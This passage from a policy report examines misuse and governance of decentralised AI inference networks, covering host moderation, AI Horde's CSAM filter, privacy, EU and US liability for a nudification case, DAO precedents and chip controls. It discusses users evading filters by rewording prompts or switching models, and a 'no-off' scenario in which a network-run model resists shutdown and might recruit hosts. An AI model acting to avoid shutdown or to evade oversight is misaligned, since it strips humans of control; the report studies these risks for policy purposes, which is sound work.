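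On AI Horde, a volunteer network that generates images and text, hosts decide whether to make adult images and which words trigger censoring, according to dbzer0's *NSFW filter is back!*. A host can detect a forbidden request by checking the prompt or the picture, but it can only penalise the user by refusing the job, and another host may accept it.

A host can even lose money by refusing a request if the network checks its work. Suppose a Gonka host answers the ransomware request with its own refusal, although the model would have complied. A validator that re-runs the job gets ransomware, so the host appears to have cheated and may lose collateral. Networks that want hosts to screen requests would need to let them report a refusal without treating it as a false answer.

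### The rules and how networks enforce them

Chutes' prohibited uses resemble those of a conventional provider and include malware, fraud, mass-casualty weapons, CSAM and unauthorised sexual images of real people. The company screens accounts and payments for sanctions and reports apparent CSAM to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American body that receives such reports.

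The terms are stricter for models outside enclaves. Conventional companies run many of these models on their own servers, although Chutes is known as a decentralised network. Users of these models may not generate pornography or campaign for political candidates at scale. The companies can filter requests and require Chutes to suspend a user without notice. Under Chutes' *Privacy Policy*, the companies may keep for up to two years any content that their safety systems flag.

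These extra rules don't apply to the enclave models, which independent hosts run. The decentralised part of Chutes therefore has looser rules, and breaches there are harder to detect. If a filter blocks a user's request, they can switch to an enclave model on the same service.

Agar describes enforcement by Chutes against businesses that overused cheap subscriptions. This shows that Chutes can spot unusual accounts and act on them, but Agar doesn't mention harmful content.

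On Gonka, each broker sets its own terms, and other networks divide responsibility in similar ways. Tangle Router's *Privacy Policy* (2026) states that its gateway doesn't log prompts by default and that each host declares its own data policy. Users can choose hosts by those policies, which helps anyone who wants no record, whether a journalist or a fraudster. AI Power Grid's *Use and Privacy Policy* mentions safety measures but disclaims control over what the models generate.

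### Misuse on AI Horde

In *AI-powered anti-CSAM filter for Stable Diffusion*, dbzer0, the founder of AI Horde, reports that people have repeatedly tried to generate CSAM on the network since he created it. He banned this from the start and spent weeks of working time trying to stop it.

His first measures included blocking connections through virtual private networks, which hide a user's internet address, and checking the words in every prompt. He kept extending the word filter as some users reworded their requests. He concluded that this was "inherently a losing game" and also had each host's computer scan the finished image.

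The scan uses an AI model that scores how well certain words describe a picture. It looks separately for signs of children and of sexual content, and censors the image only if it finds both. The founder then had to correct mistakes. For example, pictures of pregnant women scored high for "infant", so he made the software check for pregnancy too. Suspicious wording in the prompt can add 0.05 to a score, which can tip a borderline case because most scores fall between 0.13 and 0.22.

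dbzer0 reports few false alarms in his own tests, mainly with anime. He doesn't expect the filter to catch everything, but hopes it will frustrate offenders into leaving. In his *Epic AI Horde Documentation Update*, he also describes fighting off a "raid" on the network's text service.

Some of these controls remained possible even when users were anonymous. According to AI Horde's documentation, most fulfilled requests come from anonymous users, but the privacy policy of AI Horde (2024) allows the service to record their internet addresses and prompts. The founder says that some offenders didn't hide their addresses while the service recorded their failed attempts. His filter also worked on volunteers' computers even though the volunteers didn't know who had sent the job.

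But the controls depend on who runs the network. AI Horde is free software, and its founder told a critic of the filter that he was welcome to run an uncensored version himself. That version would need its own volunteer hosts, who would have good reason to hesitate because having such images on their computers could get them into serious legal trouble.

Ordinary AI websites have the same problem. Bellingcat's *OpenDream Claims to be an AI Art Platform* (2024) found that users of OpenDream, an image-generation site, had produced CSAM. The site's payment page, which the payment company Stripe ran, stopped working in late July 2024. Stripe wouldn't comment, so it isn't certain that misuse was the reason, but Stripe bans such content and has taken down payment pages for other AI sites. A payment company can put pressure on a network too, although Chutes accepts cryptocurrency as well as Stripe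 payments. Neither case includes a rate of misuse per request, so they can't show whether networks attract more misuse than conventional services.

### Privacy and monitoring

Logs that help catch a ransomware author also record a patient's questions about an illness or a journalist's work on a leak. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance rather than financial reporting. It isn't settled how much of such monitoring is allowed under privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

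Chutes promises not to store the prompts and answers that pass through its API, with a few exceptions. One lets it keep specific records to investigate CSAM, credible threats of violence or attacks on its service. Chutes also offers a discount to users who let it record their prompts for research, but the exceptions don't mention this. With end-to-end encryption, the exceptions don't apply because Chutes never has the content in readable form, and it could give police with a valid order only encrypted text.

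Chutes does keep internet addresses in its security logs for 90 days, and details such as the time, model and number of tokens for two years. These records could help the police confirm when a suspect used the service, but not what he asked for. By contrast, the conventional cloud firm described in DigitalOcean's *AI Data Privacy* keeps content that breaks its rules for up to a year as evidence.

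A service can protect a user's identity without hiding the request. DuckDuckGo, the search company, passes chats to conventional AI providers without revealing users' internet addresses, and the providers can still read and refuse prompts. A decentralised network could similarly let a host report a job by its number to the gateway, which could suspend the account without telling the host whose it was. But the host would need to be able to read the prompt, so the user would have to trust a stranger with it.

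A filter inside the enclave could block a request without showing the text to anybody. But because the requests would be encrypted, nobody would see the filter's mistakes unless a user complained. AI Horde's founder could improve his filter because he was able to study its mistakes. A filter that checked each conversation separately would also miss a criminal who split a task into innocent-looking parts across several conversations.

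A network on ordinary hardware can easily have both weak privacy and weak oversight, because strangers can read the prompts but may have no duty to report what they see.

### Can anyone switch a model off?

A company can withdraw a closed model because it controls the copies. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the files from its page, but it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded. A network can stop serving the model. Chutes may retire any model at any time, and Gonka's hosts can vote to remove one from their list. But any host that disagrees still has its copy and can offer it elsewhere.

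An unwilling network is easier to shut down when its hosts shard the model than when each stores a whole copy. If 100 hosts each have a copy, an authority must stop all of them, because even one can still answer a few people's requests. But if 100 gaming cards share the trillion-parameter model from the earlier example, which needs 25 cards, the authority only has to disconnect 76, because the remaining 24 can't hold it. This advantage disappears if new hosts join faster than the authority can find the old ones.

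An authority acting against today's networks would start with Chutes, a Delaware company, or Gonka's approved gateways rather than the hosts. Acting against those companies could quickly cut off most users, although the hosts might later organise around a new gateway.

In *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem*, Long (2024) imagines a harder case, in which a network has trained a powerful model and now runs it without any participant being able to extract its weights. Long works at Pluralis Research, which is developing models protected in this way. The model keeps working as long as the remaining machines can hold it. If it earns money, hosts have a reason to stay and newcomers to join. A model that could influence people might even recruit more hosts. To stop it, nearly all the hosts would have to withdraw their machines within a short time.

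While the model was still in training, outsiders could sabotage it by joining the network and submitting false results. This would be expensive, and it wouldn't work if the network could check every contribution cheaply and almost perfectly. In that case, Long thinks the only option left might be physical, such as disrupting the communications the network relies on. He calls this "no-off problem" the most significant long-term risk of the approach.

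Long nevertheless argues that decentralised training would reduce the overall risk from frontier models. He expects companies to race each other less if pooled computers can train better models than any one company. Smaller countries could own a share of a model instead of depending on a foreign supplier. The training data and methods would be public, so people could look for hidden flaws. Nobody could take the weights and remove the safeguards, because changing the model would require the network's agreement.

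These benefits mostly don't apply to networks that run Kimi or GLM. Anyone can alter those models, and running them on a network reveals nothing new about how their developers trained them. The argument about racing also depends on networks being able to gather more computing power than the companies, but the networks' largest training runs have been about 1,000 times smaller. Even with the models Long has in mind, public training data wouldn't rule out unnoticed flaws. The safeguard against private changes is more convincing, but the design that provides it also makes the model hard to stop.

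### The added danger over open weights

Anybody can download an open-weight model, so a network is responsible only for harm that its users couldn't have done as easily without it. Kryś and colleagues recommend judging decentralised AI by this "marginal risk". They suggest that governments may not need to intervene if such AI stays well behind the frontier and defenders can develop good enough protections.

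A decentralised network might add to the danger. Publishing a large model's weights doesn't let everybody run it at scale, because that takes specialised chips that are mostly in centralised data centres, where governments can intervene. A network with no central operator might remove that opportunity, though today's networks still have gateways.

The ransomware author could instead run a small model at home without anyone watching, or rent servers for a large one. Project Arachnid's *Best Practices for Reducing the Availability of CSAM on Internet Based Services* notes that many hosting companies can't scan what customers do on rented machines and have to rely on their terms of service. Some cloud firms also offer enclaves. But if he rents, he has to pay for whole machines, and the company may know who is paying.

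A conventional inference host is much cheaper for a small job. At the April prices for Kimi K2.5, 100,000 tokens of output cost 28 cents at Together AI and 17 cents at Chutes. The difference would hardly matter to a criminal, who would care more about whether anyone could read the prompts. Chutes' encrypted enclave models are meant to prevent both the company and the host from reading them.

Such a network therefore offers an unusual combination of a large model, low prices, few identity checks and no human review. It mainly helps people who lack the money or skill to run their own servers. By Ansari's ratings, ordinary monitoring is best at stopping these same people, so losing it matters most in their case.

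Misuse can be hard to detect even on a small network. Chutes processed roughly 100 billion tokens a day in March, which was too few to threaten a large AI company but enough for a million jobs of 100,000 tokens each. A small criminal job wouldn't stand out among that many, though a large one might. Epoch AI's researchers spent about $1,000 on each of their Firefox attacks, and an account that spent that much in a day would have provided about 7 per cent of Chutes' daily revenue in March. Chutes could notice such an account from its billing records, but if the prompts were encrypted, it couldn't tell an attacker from a busy software company.

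## Who is liable when a decentralised network causes harm?

Suppose a company in Delaware opens a gateway for AI image editing in January 2027. A man in Munich uploads a photo of a colleague, asks for a nude version and gets a realistic one, which he sends to people at work. An anonymous host in Brazil made the image with an open-weight model. A validator re-ran the job and approved it, and the host earned some of the network's coins. The colleague wants the service to stop making such images, and she wants somebody to compensate her.

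She can sue the man if she can prove he did it. But he may have no money, or she may never learn who he was, so it matters whether anybody else is liable.

### Provider, deployer or neither

The EU's AI Act assigns duties by role. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges. A deployer uses a system "under its authority", except in a personal, non-professional activity. The Act also applies to providers and deployers outside the EU, such as in Delaware or Brazil, if people use the output in the EU.

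The gateway is the most likely provider, because it joins a model to a website and sells the result under its own name. This is less clear if the gateway resells a network that has its own brand. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) notes that the Act's phrase about having a system developed leaves open how much control makes somebody a provider. An anonymous host probably isn't a provider, because it puts no name on the service. It might be a deployer, since it chose to run the model, but it has little authority over what customers do with the model.

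The man in Munich is probably neither. If he made the picture for private reasons, the definition of a deployer excludes him.

### The ban on nudification

Since December 2, 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that make realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The text is in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which sets different tests for suppliers and users. A provider breaks the ban in either of two situations:

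1. The system's intended purpose is to make such images.
2. Such images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making such images.

The Delaware gateway sells general image editing, so the second test applies. The company could hardly claim that the misuse was unforeseeable. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, describes a European watchdog's test in which seven of nine leading image tools on Hugging Face undressed a woman when plainly asked to. Only 3 per cent of the tools had any moderation.

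The case would therefore depend on the gateway's safeguards. The regulation's recitals, the explanatory notes before its articles, suggest refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, abuse detection and a way for victims to report images. A gateway with none of these would probably be in breach, but one with good filters might not be, even though this image got through, because safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk can be adequate. The gateway would still have to correct misuse that it detected or that somebody reported.

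Being unable to see a request is a weak excuse for a gateway that encrypts prompts, because the regulation lists a system's architecture among the things that can make misuse foreseeable. The gateway could also have put a filter in the user's software or inside the host's enclave.

The host in Brazil has a better defence because it ran a job for pay and did not intend to create an undressed image of anyone. The validator may have generated the same image again, but only to check the host's work. Owning coins does not by itself make someone a supplier or user of the system.

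A host that strips out a model's safeguards and offers the result under its own label is liable for the altered system, which counts as a new development, according to Koever (2026) in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. The threshold for this liability is much lower than the one for taking over the developer's duties for the underlying model. CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* reports that a modification is particularly likely to trigger those duties if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. Removing refusals takes far less compute than that.

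If the man who wanted the image acted privately, the ban on use doesn't apply to him. The regulation leaves criminal law and national remedies in place to deal with him. A separate EU directive on violence against women gives every member state except Denmark until June 2027 to criminalise making and publicly sharing sexually explicit deepfakes that are likely to cause serious harm. Sending an image to a few colleagues may not count as sharing it publicly, so his liability depends largely on German law.

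### Who enforces the ban

The European Commission's AI Office alone supervises an AI system when the same corporate group made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. A gateway that serves someone else's model normally comes under national authorities. In Germany, that authority is the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal network regulator, which Koever says has received more than 40 new posts for its AI work.

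Authorities are still working out how to enforce the EU ban on AI nudification apps. Before the ban took effect, a national regulator said the practical arrangements were "not yet fully defined", according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*. The Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). It is also questioning Google, Apple and Meta about how such apps reach users, according to Stanciuc's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026).

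The maximum fine under the Act is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower, so a gateway that earned as much as Chutes did in June 2026, about $4.5 million over a year, would pay at most roughly $316,000, none of which would go to the woman in the picture.

### What a free licence excuses

The AI Act largely exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences, but not those that fall under its prohibitions or transparency rules. An open-source licence is therefore no defence to the nudification ban.

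Developers of open general-purpose models are also exempt from some documentation duties. According to CADE, the exemption applies only if the developer does not charge for the model, publishes its weights, architecture and usage information, and has not made a model with systemic risk. This exemption does not affect who is liable for a harmful image.

The developer's best argument is that it released a model rather than a system. The Act treats a model as a component that becomes a system when someone adds other parts, such as a user interface. This argument works for a developer that published only weights, but less well for one that published a ready-to-run image editor. The regulation mentions open-source releases when it discusses which corrections are reasonable, so lawmakers evidently expected the ban to cover some of these releases.

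Even then, the developer would be liable only if the product could make such images without significant technical modification. Retraining a model to remove its refusals is probably a significant modification, but switching off a filter by changing a line in a settings file probably isn't.

Koever reports that the campaign group AlgorithmWatch warned that making developers liable for every possible misuse would cripple open research and leave the market to the biggest companies. The ban partly meets that concern. Ansari cites a more general criticism, that the Act puts duties on model developers but leaves liability for harm at the deployment stage largely unresolved. The ban improves on this by setting a separate test for the company that runs the service, but it does not provide compensation for victims.

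### Compensation in the EU

The revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) lets people claim compensation for a defective product without proving that anybody was careless. It covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, so it would apply to a gateway that launched in January. The directive treats software as a product, including AI that people use over the internet.

The victim needn't have bought anything, so the woman in the picture could claim. But the directive covers only death, physical injury, "medically recognised" harm to mental health, damaged property and lost data. Humiliation or a breach of privacy isn't enough. She would need something like a diagnosis of depression and evidence that the image caused it.

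She would also have to show that the service was defective. If it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm, the court must presume a defect unless the defendant disproves it. She could argue that the nudification ban is such a requirement, though no court has had time to decide. The man's wrongdoing wouldn't reduce what the gateway owed her.

Other parties are harder to sue under the directive:

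- **The developer.** The directive excludes free and open-source software that somebody develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist is safe. A company that gives away weights to attract customers for its paid service has a weaker claim to the exclusion.
- **The host.** A digital service that a product needs in order to work can count as a component. The host might be liable as its supplier if the gateway controlled or approved the service, and if the defect was in the host's part.
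- **An online marketplace.** Some gateways list hosts and let customers choose. Such a platform can be liable if it gives the average consumer the impression that it supplies the product itself, and then fails to name a responsible business in the EU within a month of the victim's request.

EU data protection law may serve her better, because it allows compensation for distress without a medical diagnosis. Her photo is personal data, and both the gateway and the host processed it. The law exempts private individuals for purely personal activities, but not the companies that give them the means to process personal data. She would still have to prove that the company broke the law and that the breach caused her distress.

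### If she sues in the United States

She could also sue the gateway in Delaware. An American judge might apply German law to an injury in Munich. If the judge applied American law, the gateway would probably first invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in its defence, which protects online services from liability for information that somebody else provided.

That protection does not cover a service that helped create the information. The man supplied the photo and the request, but the model made the nude image, so the gateway's defence looks weak. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that AI-generated text might fall outside Section 230, but the Court did not decide the question in that case.

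Product liability is mostly state law, and courts have long disagreed about whether software is a product. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let her product claims proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas expressed in it. The judge also allowed a claim that Google was liable as a component maker because it had allegedly helped build its technology into the app. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury had decided either claim. A developer that publishes weights and has no contact with the gateway is much further removed from the final product than Google was.

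To prove negligence, the woman must show that the defendant owed her reasonable care, failed to provide it and caused her harm. The man's deliberate act makes causation harder to prove, unless the defendant should have expected it. A gateway that ignored earlier complaints is therefore more likely to be liable than a host that handled one job among thousands. Many states also restrict claims for purely emotional harm.

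The Take It Down Act of 2025 may give her quicker relief. The Act makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate deepfakes without consent and requires social media platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. But it does not require a gateway to stop making the images.

### When there is no company to sue

The Delaware gateway makes this case fairly easy. If the network's members instead ran the gateway together and had never registered a company, it would be harder to say who is liable. Courts have faced this question with decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups, mostly in finance, that make decisions by coin votes.

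#### Ooki DAO

In 2021, a company called bZeroX handed its trading protocol over to a DAO. One of the company's founders told supporters this would make the project future-proof against regulators. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) sued the DAO in 2022 for offering illegal trading. The agency delivered the court papers through the website's help box and forum and, at the judge's direction, to the two founders as known coin holders.

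In June 2023 the court held that the DAO was an unincorporated association that the CFTC could sue. It ordered the DAO to pay $643,542 and shut down its website. Nobody had appeared to defend the DAO, so the court's reasoning was never properly challenged.

A European regulator could try something similar with an AI network. The AI Act's definition of a provider includes any "other body" as well as people and companies, so a group that offers a service under a shared name might qualify.

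#### Samuels v. Lido DAO

Andrew Samuels sued in California after losing money on the coin issued by Lido, a DAO that pools cryptocurrency to earn rewards. Under California law, people who carry on a business together for profit can be partners even if they never meant to form a partnership. Each partner is then personally liable for the partnership's debts.

In November 2024 the judge decided that Samuels could sue Lido as a partnership. He also let the claims proceed against three investment firms, Paradigm, Andreessen Horowitz and Dragonfly, because Samuels alleged that they had taken part in running Lido. He dismissed the claims against a fourth investor, Robot Ventures, because Samuels had not alleged that it had done so. At this stage the judge had to assume that Samuels's allegations were true, so he did not find anybody liable.

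Gonka fits this reasoning best of the AI networks. Its hosts vote on prices and approved models, and they share the newly issued coins. A court that treated them as partners could make a host with one server liable for an image that a different host produced, which would frighten off the more careful hosts first. Most holders of Bittensor's coin are more like Robot Ventures, because they have no vote on the software. The people who hold the upgrade keys or own a subnet are more likely to be defendants.

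Partnership only spreads liability among the members. The woman would still have to show that the network itself had wronged her.

#### Tornado Cash

Tornado Cash is a set of programs on a blockchain that hide where cryptocurrency came from. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022 after North Korean hackers used it. In November 2024 a federal appeals court held that the Treasury couldn't sanction the programs that nobody could change, because nobody owned or controlled them, so they weren't property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

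In May 2024 a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, a developer of the cryptocurrency mixer Tornado Cash, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. He argued that he couldn't control how criminals used software that ran by itself, but the court rejected this because he had helped design it without effective barriers to such use. He appealed, and the court released him under electronic monitoring in February 2025. In August 2025 a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, a co-founder, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on the more serious charges of money laundering and evading sanctions. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

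The appeals court's reasoning suits published weights, which a developer can't recall, but not inference. Tornado Cash's programs keep running as long as the blockchain does, whereas an inference host has to supply a machine and electricity for every image and can stop at any time. The Dutch ruling is the more worrying precedent for the founders of an AI network, particularly if they deliberately leave out safeguards. But it is a criminal judgment about money laundering, and a victim seeking damages would have to prove a different wrong.

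A developer can point to *Risley v. Universal Navigation* instead. Investors who bought scam coins on the Uniswap exchange sued the company that created it. In 2023 a New York judge dismissed the case, comparing it to suing the maker of a self-driving car because someone used it to rob a bank.

### Finding somebody who can pay

Lau (2026) argues in *Between Concentration and Decentralization* that decentralisation can "dissolve accountability structures", because a decentralised model has no clear owner and a victim may be unable to trace who is responsible. Lau's example is Tornado Cash, which kept running after a co-founder went to prison. The argument combines problems that the woman in Munich would face separately. Somebody may owe her a duty but be impossible to identify, unable to pay or beyond a court's reach.

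| Party | Case against it | Can she identify it? | Can it pay? | Can a court reach it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | Strong, under national law | Perhaps, from the gateway's records | Often not | Yes, in Germany |
| Gateway | Strong if its safeguards were poor | Yes, if it is a registered company | Perhaps, up to the company's own assets | Yes, in Delaware |
| Model's developer | Weak if it published only weights | Usually | Often | Depends on the country |
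| Host | Weak, unless it altered the model or knew about the misuse | Often not | Seldom much | In Brazil, if she finds it |
| Validator | Very weak | Often not | Seldom much | Depends on the country |
| Coin holders | Weak, unless they help run the network | Large investors, perhaps | Large investors, yes | Depends on the country |

Lau's claim is too strong for today's networks. Chutes is a Delaware company, Gonka keeps a list of approved accounts, and several projects have well-known founders and investment firms behind them. A German court could order the gateway to pay compensation. American courts often enforce foreign judgments for compensation but generally won't collect a foreign government's fines, so a private claim might be easier to enforce than the regulator's penalty.

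The claim holds better for hosts. They may be anonymous even to the gateway, and on a network with encrypted prompts they can truthfully say they didn't know what they were making. Encryption also makes it harder to prove what the user asked for. If the gateway deletes its connection records after 90 days, as Chutes does, a victim who discovers the image in the fourth month may have lost the best evidence of who requested it. Under EU rules that began to apply in August 2026, providers must put machine-readable marks on AI-generated images (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). A mark can help the victim show that the image is fake, but it needn't identify who requested it.

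Some of these difficulties have little to do with decentralisation. A conventional "undressing" website can also hide its owners, operate from a distant country and have no money to pay a victim who wins in court. But closing such a website stops its service. If the Delaware company goes bankrupt, its hosts can take jobs from another gateway the next day, and the victim would have to start again with a new defendant.

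## Which rules could reach the networks, and at what cost?

A victim who bankrupts one gateway hasn't stopped its hosts. Governments can also act before any harm occurs, by setting rules for gateways, hosts, chip makers or the developers that publish weights. Three cases show how far each rule would get:

- **Company gateway.** A registered company passes customers' requests to independent hosts, as Chutes does.
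- **Network with no operator.** Seventy-five gaming cards in homes around the world share Kimi K3.1 Pro, and users' own software contacts the hosts directly. Petals is the nearest existing example. At almost four seconds per token, few people would choose such a network now, but strict rules for gateways might drive some users to it.
- **Private machine.** Somebody runs a smaller open-weight model at home.

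| Option | Company gateway | Network with no operator | Private machine | What one country can do alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties on gateways | Work if the company complies | Nobody to comply | No effect | Fine or block services its residents use |
| Duties on large hosts | Work for hosts it can find | Gaming cards are too small to count | No effect | Bind hosts on its own soil |
| Location checks in chips | Show where data-centre hosts are | Miss gaming cards | Miss gaming cards | The US can demand them from Nvidia |
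| Chip licences | Could disable a known offender's machines | Only if gaming cards need licences | Only if gaming cards need licences | The US could try, but other countries would resist |
| Limits on publishing weights | Keep a new model off the network | Same | Same | Bind its own developers |
| Competition law, public computing, guaranteed access | Give users an alternative | Same | Same | A lot, especially in a large market |
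| Stronger defences | Reduce the damage from misuse | Same | Same | Protect its own hospitals, schools and companies |

### Duties on gateways and large hosts

Policy researchers Janet Egan and Lennart Heim have proposed that cloud firms add up the chip-hours each customer uses, with warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that a firm could do this without looking at the customer's data or code. A gateway operator could count tokens the same way and might ask for a legal name once an account passes 100 million output tokens in a month, which cost $172 at Chutes' April price for Kimi K2.5. Few students would reach that limit, but a $1,000 job, roughly the cost of each of Epoch AI's Firefox attacks, would use nearly six times that many tokens at the same price.

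Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter essay, objects that a threshold gives people "precise instructions" for avoiding the check. The objection, made about training, is stronger for inference, because the attacker could open six accounts and lose nothing. Ansari's later study of inference adds that checks designed for training are built for a few large customers and long jobs, while inference services receive huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Identity checks at a gateway would therefore catch careless customers more reliably than determined ones.

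Requiring incident reports would be cheaper. A gateway would tell a regulator about serious misuse that it detected or that a victim reported. A gateway that encrypts prompts would detect very little misuse itself, but it could still pass on complaints.

Regulators could require large hosts to register and to prove, through attestation, which model they had loaded. Deciding which hosts count as large is difficult. In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) suggests registering any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory on data-centre chips, though one passage gives 4,000 gigabytes instead. Rahman chose these thresholds to expose secret training runs, and works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants an international agreement to restrict AI training.

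For inference, that line would exempt a Gonka host with the minimum 320 gigabytes and a host that runs Amazon's Ergo on a single 640-gigabyte server. It would cover a host with a whole copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which needs 1,500 gigabytes at 4 bits. But three owners with one server each could split Kimi between them and stay below the line, adding 0.15 seconds of network delay per token. The exemption is meant for hobbyists, but it would also apply to the entire network of 75 gaming cards, because no owner has more than one card and the cards don't use high-bandwidth memory. Together the cards have about as much computing power as 25 H100s, if each is an RTX 4090.

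These duties would hurt small gateways the most. At its June rate, Chutes takes in about $4.5 million a year, so even a small compliance team would use up a noticeable share. Fireworks takes in that much in two days. Chutes would also lose customers who came because it asked for only a username, and some of them would move to a gateway in a more permissive country. To limit such moves, Heim and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, suggest copying the Financial Action Task Force. Its members agree to common rules against money laundering and review one another's compliance without a formal treaty.

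### Controls in and around chips

A location check limits how far away a chip can be by timing its replies. A trusted server sends the chip a random challenge, the chip signs it with a secret key, and the server times the reply. A reply within 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away, because even light couldn't make a longer round trip in that time. The owner can slow the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years.

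Such a check could confirm that a host's chips were in Malaysia, as the host had declared, but it wouldn't show that a customer in Shenzhen was using them remotely. Location checks therefore help much more against smuggling than against the remote access that networks provide.

Workload reporting is meant to establish what a chip is doing, which software can guess fairly well from power use, network traffic and memory activity. In one set of tests, software recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model, although Ansari found no systematic tests against people trying to fool it. The method has a more basic problem with inference, since a hospital and a ransomware gang can put exactly the same load on a chip.

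Licensing would be the most far-reaching rule. Each chip would need a digital licence that a regulator periodically renewed, and under one proposal the chip would drop to 1 per cent of its normal performance when the licence expired. Another design spreads 10,000 small security blocks across the chip, each with about 40,000 transistors. Together they would use about 400 million transistors, or 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion on an H100. Ansari thinks blocks this small leave little room for protection against physical attacks.

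In April 2026 Ansari rated 20 controls of this kind. These are the ones that matter most for networks:

| Rating | Controls |
|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Cloud firms' usage records; recognising AI training on cooperative clouds; physical inspections; export controls |
| Near-term (needs engineering, but no basic research) | Customer identity checks; a registry of chips; location checks by software |
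| Requires R&D | Counting operations on the chip; attestation of work on AI chips to a regulator's standard; off-switches; licences that the hardware enforces |
| Speculative | Training runs that start only when several parties approve; built-in limits on the links between chips |

The controls that could stop a host are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip controls would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. A programme that started now would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. By then governments may have less influence over chip design, because Ansari expects that the few companies able to make advanced chips today will start to lose their dominance at some point between about 2032 and 2036. Most of the 20 controls are designed for training, and Ansari found no comprehensive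 plan for using them on inference.

The more powerful these controls are, the more serious critics' objections become. Usage records can expose trade secrets and private activity. A licensing system would create keys that a thief could use to disable large numbers of chips. Ansari expects that well-funded criminals could physically attack individual chips and that states could dismantle them, but that neither could do this to thousands of chips. The bigger danger from a hostile state is a backdoor added at the factory.

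The political objection is harder to answer with better engineering. Remote licensing would let the United States switch off computers in countries that bought its chips. Some researchers propose requiring a majority of several governments to agree first, but nobody has worked out such a system in detail. Anyone who supports decentralised AI because a single American order cut off Fable 5 has good reason to oppose chip licences, which would give Washington a similar power over hosts in Brazil.

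Congress is considering a much milder measure, the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to check whether anybody has diverted an exported AI chip. Under the text that a House committee passed in March, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement, and periodic visits by auditors could satisfy it. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, objects that owners could move their chips before a scheduled visit. This worry is reasonable, but random visits would address it. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, a draft of the bill left out consumer hardware and put off any slowing of chips until after a study. Reuters reported that the bill's co-sponsor Bill Foster had originally wanted to stop unlicensed chips from starting up.

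The bill has supporters in both parties, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. Dorsey (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, argues for it in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety, points to working prototypes on H100s. The chip industry's trade association has called the tracking "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia, one of its members, seems to disagree in private. In Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Foster says the company's representatives told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't comment. In mid-November lawmakers were still considering whether to add the bill to the annual defence act. Even if the bill passes, it won't affect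 a host in Texas whose chips never left the country.

### Looking for hidden machines

Most chips already in use lack these features, so a government might have to find unregistered machines in other ways. Rahman simulated a developer that secretly trains a model at many small sites, none with more computing power than 16 H100s. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations takes 34 sites and $31 million of hardware, about three times the cost of training in one place. A run of 10<sup>26</sup> takes 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, and the model is only about as good as one trained conventionally with 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. These figures are uncertain because the experiments behind them used at most 16 copies of a model at once.

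The ratings in the table are Rahman's and concern secret training. The last column applies the same measures to inference, which Rahman did not rate.

| Measure | Against private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else | Against an inference network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap internet speeds | High | Low | Extreme | Weak if hosts keep whole copies |
| Monitor internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium | Weak |
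| Registry of chips with location checks | High | Medium | Low | Useful for data-centre hosts |
| Reward whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low | Weak, because hosts know little about customers |
| Register clusters with over 1,280 gigabytes of memory | Medium | Medium | Low | Covers few hosts |
| Inspect sites at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low | Stops one host at a time |

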